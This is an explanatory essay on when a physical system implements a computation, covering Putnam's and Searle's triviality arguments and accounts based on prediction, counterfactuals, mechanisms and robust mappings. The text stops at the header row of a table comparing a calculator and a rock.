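# Prediction as a test of whether a physical system implements a computation

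## What does it mean to say that a physical system computes something?

A physical system *implements* a computation when it carries that computation out, as a pocket calculator does with addition. Engineers say that chips implement computations, neuroscientists say it of brains, and machine-learning researchers say it of artificial neural networks. Philosophers have argued for decades over what makes such a claim true, because a computation is abstract, while a chip is a physical object. The usual way to connect the two is a *mapping*, a rule that assigns computational states to physical states. But with enough ingenuity, a person can map almost any object to almost any computation. In a *triviality argument*, a philosopher uses this fact to conclude that, on a given account of implementation, almost every system implements almost every computation.

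One proposal for blocking such arguments is the *predictive criterion*, under which a mapping is acceptable only if, once fixed, it yields accurate predictions of the system. Whether the criterion works matters for how researchers decide which algorithm a neural network runs, and for whether a computational description of a brain or a machine could bear on its being conscious. The proposal responds to a difficulty that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam set out in 1988 as a theorem about rocks and other ordinary objects.

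### States, transitions and algorithms

The mathematical theory of computation dates from the 1930s, when Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined exactly what a step-by-step procedure can calculate. Turing used an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions. Most of the debate over implementation uses a simpler model, the *finite-state automaton*, which has a finite number of *states* and a table of *transitions* that fixes which state follows which. One of the smallest has two states, A and B, where B follows A and A follows B. If it starts in A, it runs A, B, A, B and so on forever. These transitions alone define the states, so being in A means only that B comes next, not that anything has a particular temperature or voltage.

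An automaton can also take inputs and give outputs. Its table then lists the next state and the output for each combination of state and input, so the same state can lead to different next states depending on the input. Suppose an automaton has the states Even and Odd and reads a string of 0s and 1s. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, a 1 switches it, and after each digit the automaton outputs the name of its new state. If it starts in Even and reads 1, 0, 1, 1, it goes through Odd, Odd, Even, Odd. Its state after each digit shows whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s so far.

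The *input–output function* that a system computes pairs every possible input with its output. An *algorithm* is a procedure for getting from input to output, and many algorithms can compute the same function. A machine that multiplies six by eight might add up eight sixes, or it might look up the answer in a stored table. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) gives an extreme example of two automata with the same input–output function. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other tests exhaustively whether the number is prime, but outputs zero at every step and again at the end, whatever the result. Their internal workings have almost nothing in common. The claim that a brain or a network runs a particular algorithm is therefore about its internal workings, and even a perfect record of its inputs and outputs would not settle it.

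### The simple mapping account

In papers of the 1960s, Putnam gave an early answer to the question of what connects the table with the object. Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the *simple mapping account*. On this account, a physical system implements a computation if there is a mapping *f* from its physical states to the computation's states under which the transitions match. Whenever the system is in a physical state *p*, and the table leads from *f*(*p*) to some next state, the system must go into a physical state *q* for which *f*(*q*) is that next state. Letting the object change and then translating its new state should therefore give the same result as translating its current state and then looking up the next one in the table.

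A real object has a continuum of physical states and an automaton has only a handful, so the mapping has to group physical states together. Engineers routinely and uncontroversially do this when they count every voltage above some threshold as a 1 and every voltage below it as a 0. But the simple mapping account puts no limit on which physical states can be grouped together.

This account of computation places few requirements on what a system is made of. The same computation can run on cogs, water in pipes or transistors, and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn once suggested that a group of pigeons could carry it out by pecking in the right order. This appealed to people who thought of the mind as something like a program that runs on a brain but might also run on other hardware.

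*Computation in Physical Systems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates a drawback of the simple mapping account with a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 "0", and T+1 and T+3 "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. A logic gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 goes through the same sequence when it takes its own output as its next input. By the simple mapping account, the rock therefore implements that gate.

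### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam generalised the construction. A small version uses a rock over six minutes. The rock is in physical state p1 in the first minute, p2 in the second, and so on up to p6, and no state repeats. The aim is to match the rock to an automaton that alternates between states A and B.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
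|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 | p6 |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Three-state automaton | X | Y | Z | X | Y | Z |

If we define A as "p1 or p3 or p5" and B as "p2 or p4 or p6", the rock goes to B every time it is in A, and goes to A every time it is in B with a minute still to run. These transitions match the automaton's, so the rock implements it. If we instead define X as "p1 or p4", Y as "p2 or p5" and Z as "p3 or p6", the rock's transitions match those of the three-state automaton in the last row. The rock does the same thing in both cases, and only the way we group its states changes. The same method works for any run of any automaton of this kind.

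The recipe depends on the rock never repeating a state. If p4 were the same physical state as p1, the first mapping would have to label it A in the first minute and B in the fourth, and a mapping cannot give one state two labels. Putnam rules this out with a Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. An ordinary object is an open system, which means its surroundings affect it, and it receives gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks, so its total physical state never repeats. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel, but that this would matter little because Putnam's result would still cover every system that doesn't repeat a state.

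Putnam wants the transitions to be causal, not just a sequence of labels. He therefore adds a second principle, that physical fields vary continuously, and uses it to argue that the rock's being in A, given the conditions at its boundary, determines that it will pass into B. Chalmers disputes this step and replies that a real implementation would also have made the right transitions in situations that did not occur. In Putnam's own version, the run lasts seven minutes from noon, and each physical state is a region containing every total state the rock passes through during one of those minutes.

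Putnam concluded that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). His proof covers only automata without inputs and outputs, which is a serious restriction. Putnam saw that inputs and outputs can't be assigned as freely as inner states, so for automata that have them he made a weaker claim, that a physical system with the right input–output behaviour implements *every* automaton with that behaviour. On this view, a box that always outputs zero also implements an automaton that tests for primes internally but always outputs zero. Systems could then be distinguished only by their behaviour, not by the algorithms they run. Putnam applied this result to *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by its role among other states, inputs and outputs. If his argument is right, functionalism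 collapses into behaviourism, on which having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

### The pail and the wall

This worry predates Putnam. In the 1970s Ian Hinckfuss described a pail of water standing in the sun, full of convection currents, breeding bacteria and colliding molecules. William Lycan, who published the example in 1981, asked whether all that activity might briefly realise a human program by chance. Putnam's argument about the rock doesn't depend on chance, because the person drawing the mapping can always make it fit.

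The best-known version is John Searle's. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he said that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word-processing program of the day, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would implement any program, including whatever program the brain runs. Searle offered no proof, but Shagrir (2022) recounts in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996, for a simple model of a computer whose memory registers may occupy different parts of the object at different times.

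Searle's conclusion went further than Putnam's theorem. He allowed that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the result that walls run WordStar, but he thought a deeper problem would remain. He held that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1. People assign it that status, much as they make an object a chair by sitting on it, so on his view scientists cannot discover what a brain computes from facts about the brain alone. A rule that allowed exactly one mapping per object would completely resolve Putnam's objection, but Searle could still object that the mapping depends on people assigning it.

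### What follows if every mapping counts

If the simple mapping account is right and Putnam's construction works, both the brain and the liver compute X. Searle lists stomachs, the solar system and the state of Kansas among the things that would be digital computers under such a definition. A statement that is true of everything cannot explain how brains differ from livers. The same problem arises in computer science. Programmers work hard to find faster algorithms, for instance for factoring large numbers, but Shagrir notes that a rock would already be running both the slow ones and the fast ones. We also couldn't explain why a laptop takes all night to finish a task by saying that it runs the slow algorithm, because it would be running the fast one too.

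The most discussed consequence concerns minds. *Computational functionalism* here means the view that implementing the right computation is sufficient for *phenomenal consciousness*, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. If this view is true and every physical object implements every computation, then rocks are conscious. A human brain would also implement countless computations besides its owner's, each sufficient for a separate mind.

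Shagrir observes in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that if we use the restriction on the theorem to separate people, who have eyes and hands, from rocks, which do not, the two would differ only in what they can take in and put out. Their inner organisation, which was supposed to distinguish a thinking thing from a rock, would be the same.

The simple mapping account conflicts with the idea that computation could be the basis of mind. Putnam and Searle gave up that idea. Most of those who replied to them kept it, or at least wanted it to stay arguable, and gave up the simple mapping account instead. They accept that implementation involves a mapping but deny that just any mapping will do. They disagree about what the extra condition should be, and the predictive criterion is one of several candidates.

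### Whether, which and why

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a system computes at all, which computation it performs, and whether citing that computation explains what the system does. Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, separates the first two from each other, and both from the question of what the relation between a formal structure and a physical system consists in. She argues that accounts that look like rivals often answer different questions.

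Some philosophers accept that every physical system computes something, which would mean that computing at all doesn't distinguish a laptop from a rock. Chalmers, for example, grants that a rock implements an automaton with a single, unchanging state. The view that everything computes something is called *limited pancomputationalism*. It is much weaker than *unlimited pancomputationalism*, the view that everything computes everything. A limited pancomputationalist can still say that brains and rocks perform very different computations, and try to explain their other differences that way.

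People can agree that a system computes without settling which computation it performs. Shagrir describes a device with two input wires and one output wire. It outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts in all other cases. An engineer can interpret the voltages as 0s and 1s with the threshold at either 5 volts or 2.5 volts.

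| Inputs | Output | Line at 5 volts | Line at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V and 1 V | below 2.5 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| 1 V and 7 V | 2.5 to 5 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 7 V and 7 V | above 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The device is an AND-gate (output 1 only when both inputs are 1) if the line between 0 and 1 is set at 5 volts, and an OR-gate (output 1 when at least one input is 1) if it is set at 2.5. Both readings group neighbouring voltages, rather than arbitrary states as in "p1 or p3 or p5", and both hold reliably for any input. A rule strict enough to exclude Putnam's rock could therefore easily allow both readings.

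A computation can predict what a system does without explaining how the system works. Searle typed his address on a machine that simulated a typewriter, and no one infers from this that typewriters work by running word-processing software. Similarly, a weather program can simulate a hurricane without being what drives it. Searle grants that a person who finds a pattern in a system can "predict later stages from earlier stages", but he thinks this falls well short of explaining how the system works, because the person has learned only that some cause or other is producing the pattern. A reader could agree with him and still think that successful prediction is good evidence about which computation a system performs.

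Putnam's mapping from a rock's states to an automaton's states cannot predict what the rock will do after the run it was built from. He defines the mapping knowing the whole run, and it covers only the states that occurred. When the sixth minute ends, the automaton's table gives A as the next state, but A is defined as "p1 or p3 or p5", and the rock is about to enter a state that is not on that list.

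## What would a prediction-based criterion require?

Putnam could fit his mapping to the rock because he defined it with the whole run in view. Under the predictive criterion, a person has to choose the mapping first and then use it to forecast behaviour that they haven't yet seen. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the mapping.
2. Measure the system and use the mapping to read off its computational state.
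3. Run the computation forward from that state.
4. Use the mapping to translate the result back into a physical state, or a range of them.
5. Let the system run, and compare what it does with the forecast.

An electronic two-bit counter passes easily. It has two wires, and at each tick of a clock it moves one step through the sequence 00, 01, 10, 11, then starts again at 00. In the code, a wire above 2.5 volts is a 1 and a wire below 2.5 volts is a 0. Suppose an engineer measures 4.8 volts on the left wire and 0.3 volts on the right. The counter is then in state 10 and the next state is 11, so both wires should be above 2.5 volts after the next tick and below it one tick later. The engineer can also forecast that the wires will read 10 again at the thousandth tick, because 1,000 is a multiple of four. The code stays the same throughout, and any of these forecasts could turn out to be wrong.

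The rock's mapping does much worse, because its lists end at p6. To make the forecast for the seventh minute correct, someone would have to add p7, the rock's next state, to the list for A. But the mapping doesn't help anyone work out what p7 will be, and p7 could just as easily be added to the list for B. Someone who waits until the seventh minute to add p7 has forecast nothing, and will have to add another entry in the eighth.

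A useful forecast has to be accurate and also exclude something that the system might have done. Even a rock implements Chalmers's one-state automaton, which yields the forecast that the rock will still be in that one state. This forecast is right whatever the rock does, so we learn nothing about the rock from it.

### Four strengths of prediction

The demand for accurate predictions can be weak or strong, depending on what a person has to predict. Four versions of it can be roughly ordered by strength.

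| Demand | What a person has to forecast | Example with the counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Later steps | The rest of a run that has already begun | The reading after the thousandth tick |
| 2. New inputs | Responses to untried inputs of the same kind | The effect of pressing a reset button at 01, after tests only at 11 |
| 3. Interventions | What follows when someone sets an internal part to a chosen value | The next reading after someone forces the right wire low |
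| 4. Out-of-distribution inputs | Responses to inputs of a different kind from those used to find or fit the mapping | The readings when the clock runs ten times faster |

A criterion that requires only predicting later steps would rule out the rock's mapping, but not a tape that plays a recording of the counter's voltages in a loop. Requiring correct predictions for new inputs would also rule out the tape, because pressing a reset button has no effect on a recording.

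A more elaborate imitation might keep its count in a hidden part and only display it on the two wires. It would respond correctly to the reset button. But suppose the wires read 11 and someone forces the right one low, so they read 10. If the wires hold the count, the next reading should be 11. The imitation goes to 00 instead, because its hidden count was still 11. The device does contain a counter, and the test shows only that the mapping located it in the wrong place.

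Any real device will eventually fail on out-of-distribution inputs. If the clock runs faster than the circuit can switch, the wires will stop matching the table. Most people would conclude that the circuit works as a counter only within certain limits, not that it was never a counter.

The ladder isn't strictly cumulative. Of the two boxes described earlier, one outputs zero whatever number it receives, and the other internally tests whether the number is prime but also always outputs zero. For both boxes, "it will output zero" is a correct forecast for every number, including numbers very unlike those already tried. Only inspecting or intervening on a box's internals could show which algorithm it is running.

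### Two routes around a square

In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) built an account of computing around prediction. They wanted a way to judge claims about unconventional computers, such as slime moulds that find short paths. Their account, called abstraction/representation theory, centres on a *commuting diagram*, a square with two routes from one corner to the opposite one.

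The starting corner is a physical state *p*. A representation *R* gives it an abstract description, *R*(*p*), such as a pair of binary digits. On the upper route, a person applies abstract rules *C* to the description and gets a predicted result, *C*(*R*(*p*)). On the lower route, the system itself changes under its physical dynamics *H* into a new state *H*(*p*), and the person then describes that state, which gives *R*(*H*(*p*)). The diagram commutes if both routes lead to the same description. Measurements are never perfect, so the two results only have to differ by less than a tolerance ε:

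|*C*(*R*(*p*)) − *R*(*H*(*p*))| < ε

For the counter, *R* is the 2.5-volt code, *C* is "add one, and go from 11 to 00", and *H* is whatever the circuit does between ticks. This is almost the same as the five-step test, except that it compares two descriptions. Horsman and colleagues set it up this way because representation works in only one direction. A physicist can describe an electron, but writing down a description doesn't produce an object that fits it, which takes engineering.

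If the two results disagree, the fault may lie anywhere in the square. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that it had measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, but a cable connected in an unexpected way had produced a wrong time stamp. The mistake was in *R*, the step from detector to description, and not in the theory of relativity in *C*. When a prediction about a computing system fails, the mapping, the computation or the measurement could likewise be at fault.

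In an experiment, scientists take both the upper route, through the abstract model, and the lower route, through the physical system, and compare the results. Once they trust a theory, they can skip the lower route and use the model to predict the physical system. Computing skips the upper route instead. Someone splitting a £50 restaurant bill between six friends doesn't know what 50 ÷ 6 is, so they type it into a phone, let the circuits change state, and read off the answer. Horsman and colleagues therefore define physical computing as using a physical system "to predict the outcome of an abstract evolution".

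The phone's owner is therefore predicting the result of a division, whereas the predictive criterion concerns predictions of the phone's behaviour. The two are closely linked, because the owner has reason to trust the answer only if engineers have already tested their predictions of how such circuits behave. For Horsman and colleagues, a computer requires a well-tested theory of the device, a way to encode inputs and decode outputs, at least one basic operation that turns input states into output states, and diagrams that commute. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) requires the diagrams to commute only within the device's own range of inputs and operations, so a pocket calculator doesn't have to work at extreme temperatures.

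The requirement excludes mappings chosen after the system has changed. Horsman and colleagues describe a common way of claiming that a stone or a soap bubble computes: let it change, compare its first and last states, and then pick a representation and a computation that connect them. Almost any computation will fit. But someone who needs the final state to decide which calculation took place can't use the stone to find out anything. They may also need a different representation each time, whereas a real computer's representation stays the same for every calculation.

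Some of their other cases meet only part of the criterion. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary search to configure a liquid crystal display until it computed. Nobody has a physical model of the configured display, so its users can rely on it for inputs like those in the tests but have no basis for predicting how it would handle other kinds of input or how a larger display would behave. Soap films show why such extrapolation is risky. A film stretched between pegs can get stuck in an arrangement that is not the shortest network joining them, although people often say that it computes the shortest one.

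### Does a computer need a user?

Horsman and colleagues add a condition that the five-step test doesn't include. Encoding and decoding have to happen, so something must do them. They called this the computational entity, and later the *representational entity*. Without one, they argue, a computer is just an object going through physical changes. So two identical machines could go through identical changes while only one computes, because only one has a user. They accept this, and compare the unused machine to an Egyptian inscription, which was only potentially a communication during the centuries when nobody could read hieroglyphs.

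Horsman and colleagues argue that requiring a user doesn't make computing a matter of opinion, because the presence of a user is as objective as anything else. An observer who watches a student with a calculator can test the hypothesis that the student is encoding problems and decoding answers. If a cat walks over a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving a differential equation, similar tests would count against the hypothesis that the cat is solving one. A user needn't be human or conscious, and people can be part of the computer rather than its users. For example, in an online game designed to sort gene sequences, the players are part of the computer, and the scientists who set up the game are its users.

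In *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory*, Fletcher (2018) finds these replies incomplete. The calculator example is persuasive because we readily attribute intentions to a student, but the theory provides no general test for what counts as a user. It also doesn't specify how to measure the distance between two descriptions or how small ε must be. Finally, it requires the user to have confidence in the theory of the device, and such confidence is hard to make sense of if the user is not a person.

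Fletcher also argues that the triviality problem comes back. If a rock can be its own user, then with enough physical states and a free choice of encoding it could compute almost anything. Even if only people can be users, a person could look at a rock and choose an encoding that matches its states to any problem's answers. Horsman and colleagues have replied that the person did all the computing while drawing up the encoding. Fletcher thinks this is intuitively right, but points out that no rule in the theory forbids such encodings. If we counted the work that went into an encoding as part of the computation, we might also have to count the work done by the computers used to design an ordinary laptop.

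Fletcher's remedy is to require an agent that can in principle understand the abstract objects involved, observe the outcome and gather evidence about the theory of the device. People qualify and rocks don't, but where the boundary lies is a question for cognitive science.

The theory's originators have moved in the opposite direction. Stepney and Kendon (2020), in *The representational entity in physical computing*, argue that a bacterium can be the user of computing that goes on inside it. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, extend the role to machinery. They treat the heater in a heating system as the user of the thermostat, since the thermostat works out what the heater should do next. By the same reasoning, the centrifugal governor computes, although the philosopher Tim van Gelder had made it a standard example of a device that controls something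 without computing. The governor is a pair of spinning balls that rise as a steam engine speeds up and so close its valve. An ordinary toaster still doesn't count as computing, because nothing in it compares the toast's colour with the colour its owner wants.

A heater can't gather evidence about a theory, so it would fail Fletcher's test. Horsman and colleagues can answer this because they call the heater a stand-in for the engineer who designed the system, and the engineer would pass. But nobody designed a bacterium or a brain, so neither has an engineer to stand in for.

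The predictive criterion in effect keeps the commuting diagram and drops the requirement for a user. But such a diagram exists for any system that scientists can model well, including planets and the weather, so the criterion alone doesn't distinguish these systems from computers.

### When nature supplies no blueprint

The first step of the test is easy for a device that somebody built, because its designers chose how to decode its physical states before switching it on. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, call such devices *constructed computers*. Brains, cells and ant colonies are *non-constructed computers*, and a scientist who studies one has to infer a decoding or impose one.

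Wolpert and Korbel define what it would take for a decoding to be correct. Let *f* describe how the physical system changes and *g* how an abstract machine changes. An encoding φ assigns to each machine state *y* a set of physical states φ(*y*), and sets for different machine states don't overlap. Decoding, which is the mapping in the sense used so far, runs φ backwards. The system *emulates* the machine if, for every machine state *y* and all times *t* and *t*′,

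*f*(*t*, *t*′, φ(*y*)) ⊆ φ(*g*(*t*, *t*′, *y*))

If the system starts in any physical state that stands for *y*, it must end up in a physical state that stands for the state the machine would have reached from *y* by then. For the counter, φ(10) contains every physical state with the left wire above 2.5 volts and the right wire below 2.5 volts. All of these states, including those that never occur, must lead to a state in φ(11) at the next tick.

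With the list that Putnam's method gives it, the rock fails this condition because p6 belongs to B and leads to p7, which belongs to neither A nor B. But if someone knew the rock's entire future and assigned every odd minute's state to A and every even minute's to B, the condition would hold from each minute to the next forever. Fixing a mapping in advance is therefore not quite enough to exclude rocks. The usual safeguard, which Wolpert and Korbel discuss, is to limit how much computation the encoding and decoding can use.

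The physical system has to match the computation at every step. Mathematicians have constructed idealised fluid flows in which a particle enters a certain region if and only if a given Turing machine halts. Wolpert and Korbel don't count this as emulation. A person could use the flow to learn that the machine halts, but not to follow its intermediate steps or read its output directly.

Real measurements and devices also have errors, and a mapping is of little use for prediction if a tiny disturbance ruins the result. In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) therefore define a *robust* decoder, which matches each computational state to a region of physical states, with some room for error around the intended one. A system that preserves volume as it changes, within a space of finite volume, can't robustly run even a machine that counts upwards forever. Each number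 would need its own region, and the system would have to carry each region into the next after some time. The regions could then never shrink, and infinitely many of them would have to fit into a finite space, which is impossible. So if decoders must be robust, not every system computes everything. Cotler and Rezchikov also warn that without limits on encoders and decoders, simulating a machine becomes trivial.

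Wolpert and Korbel show that a single physical system can perform infinitely many computations. They use the universal Turing machine, which takes a program and some data as input and runs the program on the data. A system that emulates such a machine will add if the program part of its input is fixed to be an addition program, and sort if it is fixed to be a sorting program. Their central question is therefore which set of machines a given system emulates, rather than which one computation it performs. Some neuroscientists narrow the options by giving an animal a task and assuming that its brain is optimised for that task, but for most natural systems nobody knows of any such goal.

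A scientist without a blueprint can still run the predictive test by looking for a mapping in one set of recordings, then using it unchanged to forecast a second set. In Wolpert and Korbel's terms, success would be evidence of emulation but not proof, because their condition covers every machine state and all times, and nobody can check them all. The condition also doesn't require forecasts or users, so a system could meet it without anyone predicting anything.

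### Implementation as accurate description

In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, the philosopher Rescorla starts from the observation that scientists and engineers use computational models to describe things. On his view, which he calls *descriptivism*, a system implements a model if and only if the model describes it accurately. A model specifies states, inputs, a rule for moving between states and perhaps a starting state. It is accurate if the system can be in those states and receive those inputs, begins in the right state when nothing interferes, and reliably follows the rule. The last condition is counterfactual. It requires that if the system were to enter a given state and receive a given input, it would go to the state the rule specifies.

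Rescorla illustrates the view with an architect who orders an elevator. The model has four states, because the door can be open or closed and the elevator can be on the first or second floor. The engineer delivers a box that never moves but contains a red light. When the architect shuts the door and presses the up button, the light goes off. The engineer explains that the box has exactly the right pattern of causes and effects, with "light on" in place of "first floor" and "light off" in place of "second floor". The architect fires the engineer, and Rescorla thinks this is fair, because the model was about floors.

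Whether the box passes the predictive test depends on whose mapping is used. The forecast that pressing the button will take the box to the second floor is false under the architect's mapping, while every forecast comes true under the engineer's. Rescorla appeals to *descriptive practice*, meaning how people in a field actually use a model, to settle which mapping is relevant. He doesn't think this makes implementation subjective. Whether a cook has followed the instruction "add salt" is a matter of fact, even though the words get their meaning only from how people use them.

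This quickly answers many triviality arguments, since Searle's wall, for example, has no door and can't travel between floors. It is less effective against arguments about the automata in Putnam's theorem, whose states are only positions in a table. Rescorla concedes that answering these arguments requires further conditions, such as the counterfactual one or a ban on unnatural groupings of physical states, and he doesn't claim to have a definitive solution. He also declines to define implementation in more basic terms, arguing that scientists get by without such definitions of force or virus.

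Rescorla holds that accuracy can involve more than correctly predicting physical behaviour. He imagines two physically identical machines that carry out the same steps on numerals, one in a society that uses base ten and the other in a society that uses base thirteen. Given "115" and "20", both produce "15". In base ten, this is the remainder when 115 is divided by 20. In base thirteen, the numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18, but dividing 187 by 26 leaves a remainder of 5. Rescorla concludes that only the base-ten machine follows the instruction to compute remainders, although anyone predicting which numerals will appear would predict the same ones for both.

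On Rescorla's view, to implement a computation is to be accurately described by a computational model, and a run of successful predictions is good evidence that the model is accurate. This puts him with Wolpert and Korbel and against Horsman and colleagues, who hold that a system nobody can use to predict anything is not a computer. The difference matters most for brains, which worked for millions of years before anyone tried to predict what they would do. Those who think brains were computing all along can treat prediction as evidence, or they can look for a user inside the organism, as Stepney and Kendon did with the bacterium.

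## Do causes, mechanisms or meanings do better than prediction?

Most philosophers who rejected the simple mapping account proposed a requirement other than prediction. Some required the right pattern of causes, some a mechanism with a function, and some states that represent something. Other philosophers kept the simple mapping account and argued that which mappings are worth using depends on people's purposes. All these proposals can be tested on a pocket calculator that handles numbers of up to six digits and on a rock warming in the sun.

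### What the calculator would have done

Suppose someone types 7 + 5 into a calculator and it shows 12. On the simple mapping account, the calculator has added if the states it went through match the steps of an addition procedure. Chalmers also requires that it would have shown 13 if the person had typed 8 + 5, and that each internal state would lead to the right next state no matter how the calculator got into it. He calls these requirements *strong conditionals*.

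Putnam's rock doesn't meet them. It went from A to B during the run, but a passing cloud might have sent it into some other state. If the automaton also has states that never came up during the run, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Chalmers adds that Putnam's argument that A determines B also relies on the conditions at the rock's boundary during the next minute, which include the effects of the sun and wind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the causal version of this objection, in which the sun, rather than the rock's current temperature, causes the rock's next temperature.

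A strong conditional is very close to a prediction. "If someone typed 8 + 5, the calculator would show 13" becomes a forecast when someone is about to type 8 + 5. Conditionals about inputs correspond to tests that require correct forecasts on new inputs, and conditionals about internal states correspond to tests that require correct forecasts after interventions. A system that satisfies all these conditionals under a fixed mapping will therefore pass any test of either kind, as long as nothing interferes with it.

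The reverse isn't true, because nobody can test every case. A six-digit calculator can do about half a trillion additions whose answers fit on its display, and checking them all at one per second would take nearly 16,000 years.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers found a counterexample to his own conditionals. It needs an object with two parts, which he calls a *clock* and a *dial*. The clock reliably goes through a series of states without repeating any, whatever its surroundings do. The dial stays in whichever position someone puts it. He thinks most physical objects probably contain both, and suggests marks on a rock as a dial.

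Take an automaton with three states, in which A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. If it starts in A, it never reaches C, so Putnam's method gives C no physical counterpart. With a clock and a dial, we can label every combination of their states:

| Clock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

The object is in C when the clock is at 1 and the dial is at 2. If it were in that state, it would go to clock 2 and dial 2, which is A, as the automaton requires. Every other entry also leads to the correct next entry, and if the clock never runs out of states, the labels can continue forever. The same method works for any automaton without inputs.

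This mapping passes the predictive test too. We can fix it in advance, and its predictions come true even if somebody turns the dial halfway through. Adding counterfactuals to the definition gave us more states to label but didn't limit how we could label them. If a person may group an object's actual states however they like, it is hard to see why they couldn't do the same with the states it might have been in. In *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, Schweizer (2019) credits Mark Bishop with showing that a mapping like Putnam's can accommodate any finite set of counterfactuals chosen beforehand. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop took up a separate dispute with Chalmers about whether transitions that never happen could make any difference to experience.

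Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Their states follow one another in a line that ends in a loop, and a videotape of someone's life could go through the same kind of sequence. Inputs make the line branch, but a similar trick still works on any object that keeps a full record of its inputs. Each history of inputs leaves such an object in a different physical state, and we can label that state with whatever state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. If the box that always outputs zero had a dial and a list of its past inputs, it would then implement the prime-testing automaton that also always outputs zero. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive, but sees no clear way to avoid it as long as each state is a single label with no parts.

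### States with separate parts

His remedy is the *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of values. For example, the state of the calculator's memory is a long list of 0s and 1s. Each entry has a rule that gives its next value, which can depend on the whole list and on the input. To implement the automaton, an object needs a separate region for each entry, and the regions have to follow the rules for every combination of values. The calculator can do this because its circuits hold different digits in different places.

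A record of inputs is no longer enough. Suppose an object has three parts, each with its own record. The first part's next state depends only on its own record and the new input, but the automaton's rules almost always require it to depend on the other two parts as well. The trick works only if every part copies the records of all three at every step. The records then triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start, which is too long for any rock to hold. Chalmers admits that such an object would still meet his definition, although he thinks it shouldn't count. He suggests that a further condition might help, such as a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details to future work.

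Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* shows that a much smaller object can raise the problem. A weighing scale can hold five weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grams, each in its own spot on the pan. Every combination gives a different reading, so the pointer shows which weights are present. If we label the readings 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on "prime" and the others "not prime", the scale would test numbers for primality in one step. If we instead let the *absence* of the 1-gram and 16-gram weights stand for a 1, an empty scale would compute that 17 is prime. The parts are in separate places and every prediction comes true, but whoever chose the labels did the arithmetic.

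Mallah therefore limits what a physical state may reveal about the earlier values that produced it. If the state stands for some value, we shouldn't be able to learn more about those earlier values from the state than from the value itself. This rules out a mapping in which a pointer at 17 grams stands for the answer "prime", because we can work out exactly which weights are on the pan from the pointer, but only that they add up to a prime number from the answer. Mallah also replaces Chalmers's separate regions with a rule that the physical variables behind one part of the state mustn't reveal the other parts. These rules turn out to be too strict, so Mallah adds several exceptions. For example, a pointer can be very slightly sensitive to information it shouldn't reveal, as long as the mapping ignores the difference. A real calculator would probably need that exception, because the voltage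 on a wire can vary a little with the inputs that produced it.

Brown also argues, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, that combinatorial-state automata are bad at distinguishing algorithms, because they don't represent algorithms clearly and can perform any computation in a single step. This matters because an account of implementation was supposed to let us determine which algorithm a system runs, not just whether it runs one.

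### Parts with a job to do

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini starts from how biologists explain digestion or breathing. They divide the body into parts, find out what each part is for, and show how the parts work together. On his *mechanistic account*, a computing system is a mechanism of this kind whose function is to process things such as strings of digits according to a rule. The rule can't depend on what the strings are made of. Cogs could do a calculator's job but not a stomach's, because digestion has to break down food. On this account, the rock doesn't compute because its parts have no function.

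This account has the important advantage of allowing for mistakes. Suppose a circuit fails and the calculator shows 13 for 7 + 5. On a purely causal account, the calculator now correctly implements some other function. Piccinini can say that it was supposed to add and failed. Under the predictive criterion, the 13 only means that the forecast of 12 was wrong. An engineer could make better forecasts by describing what the faulty circuit does, but that description would leave out the fact that the circuit is faulty.

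Piccinini needs to explain where functions come from. Artefacts get them from their designers, and organs from natural selection. Schweizer replies that in both cases people are projecting purposes onto physical processes, since natural selection doesn't literally choose anything. I think he dismisses biology too quickly, but his reply shows that Piccinini's account depends on a theory of function that no test of the calculator's behaviour could supply.

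More recently, Piccinini and Neal Anderson proposed a *robust mapping account*, which sets conditions on the mapping itself and doesn't rely on functions. *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* (Kersten 2026), a review of their 2024 book, lists the account's four criteria. The table applies these criteria to the calculator and to a rock with a clock and a dial.

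| Criterion | Requirement | Calculator | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
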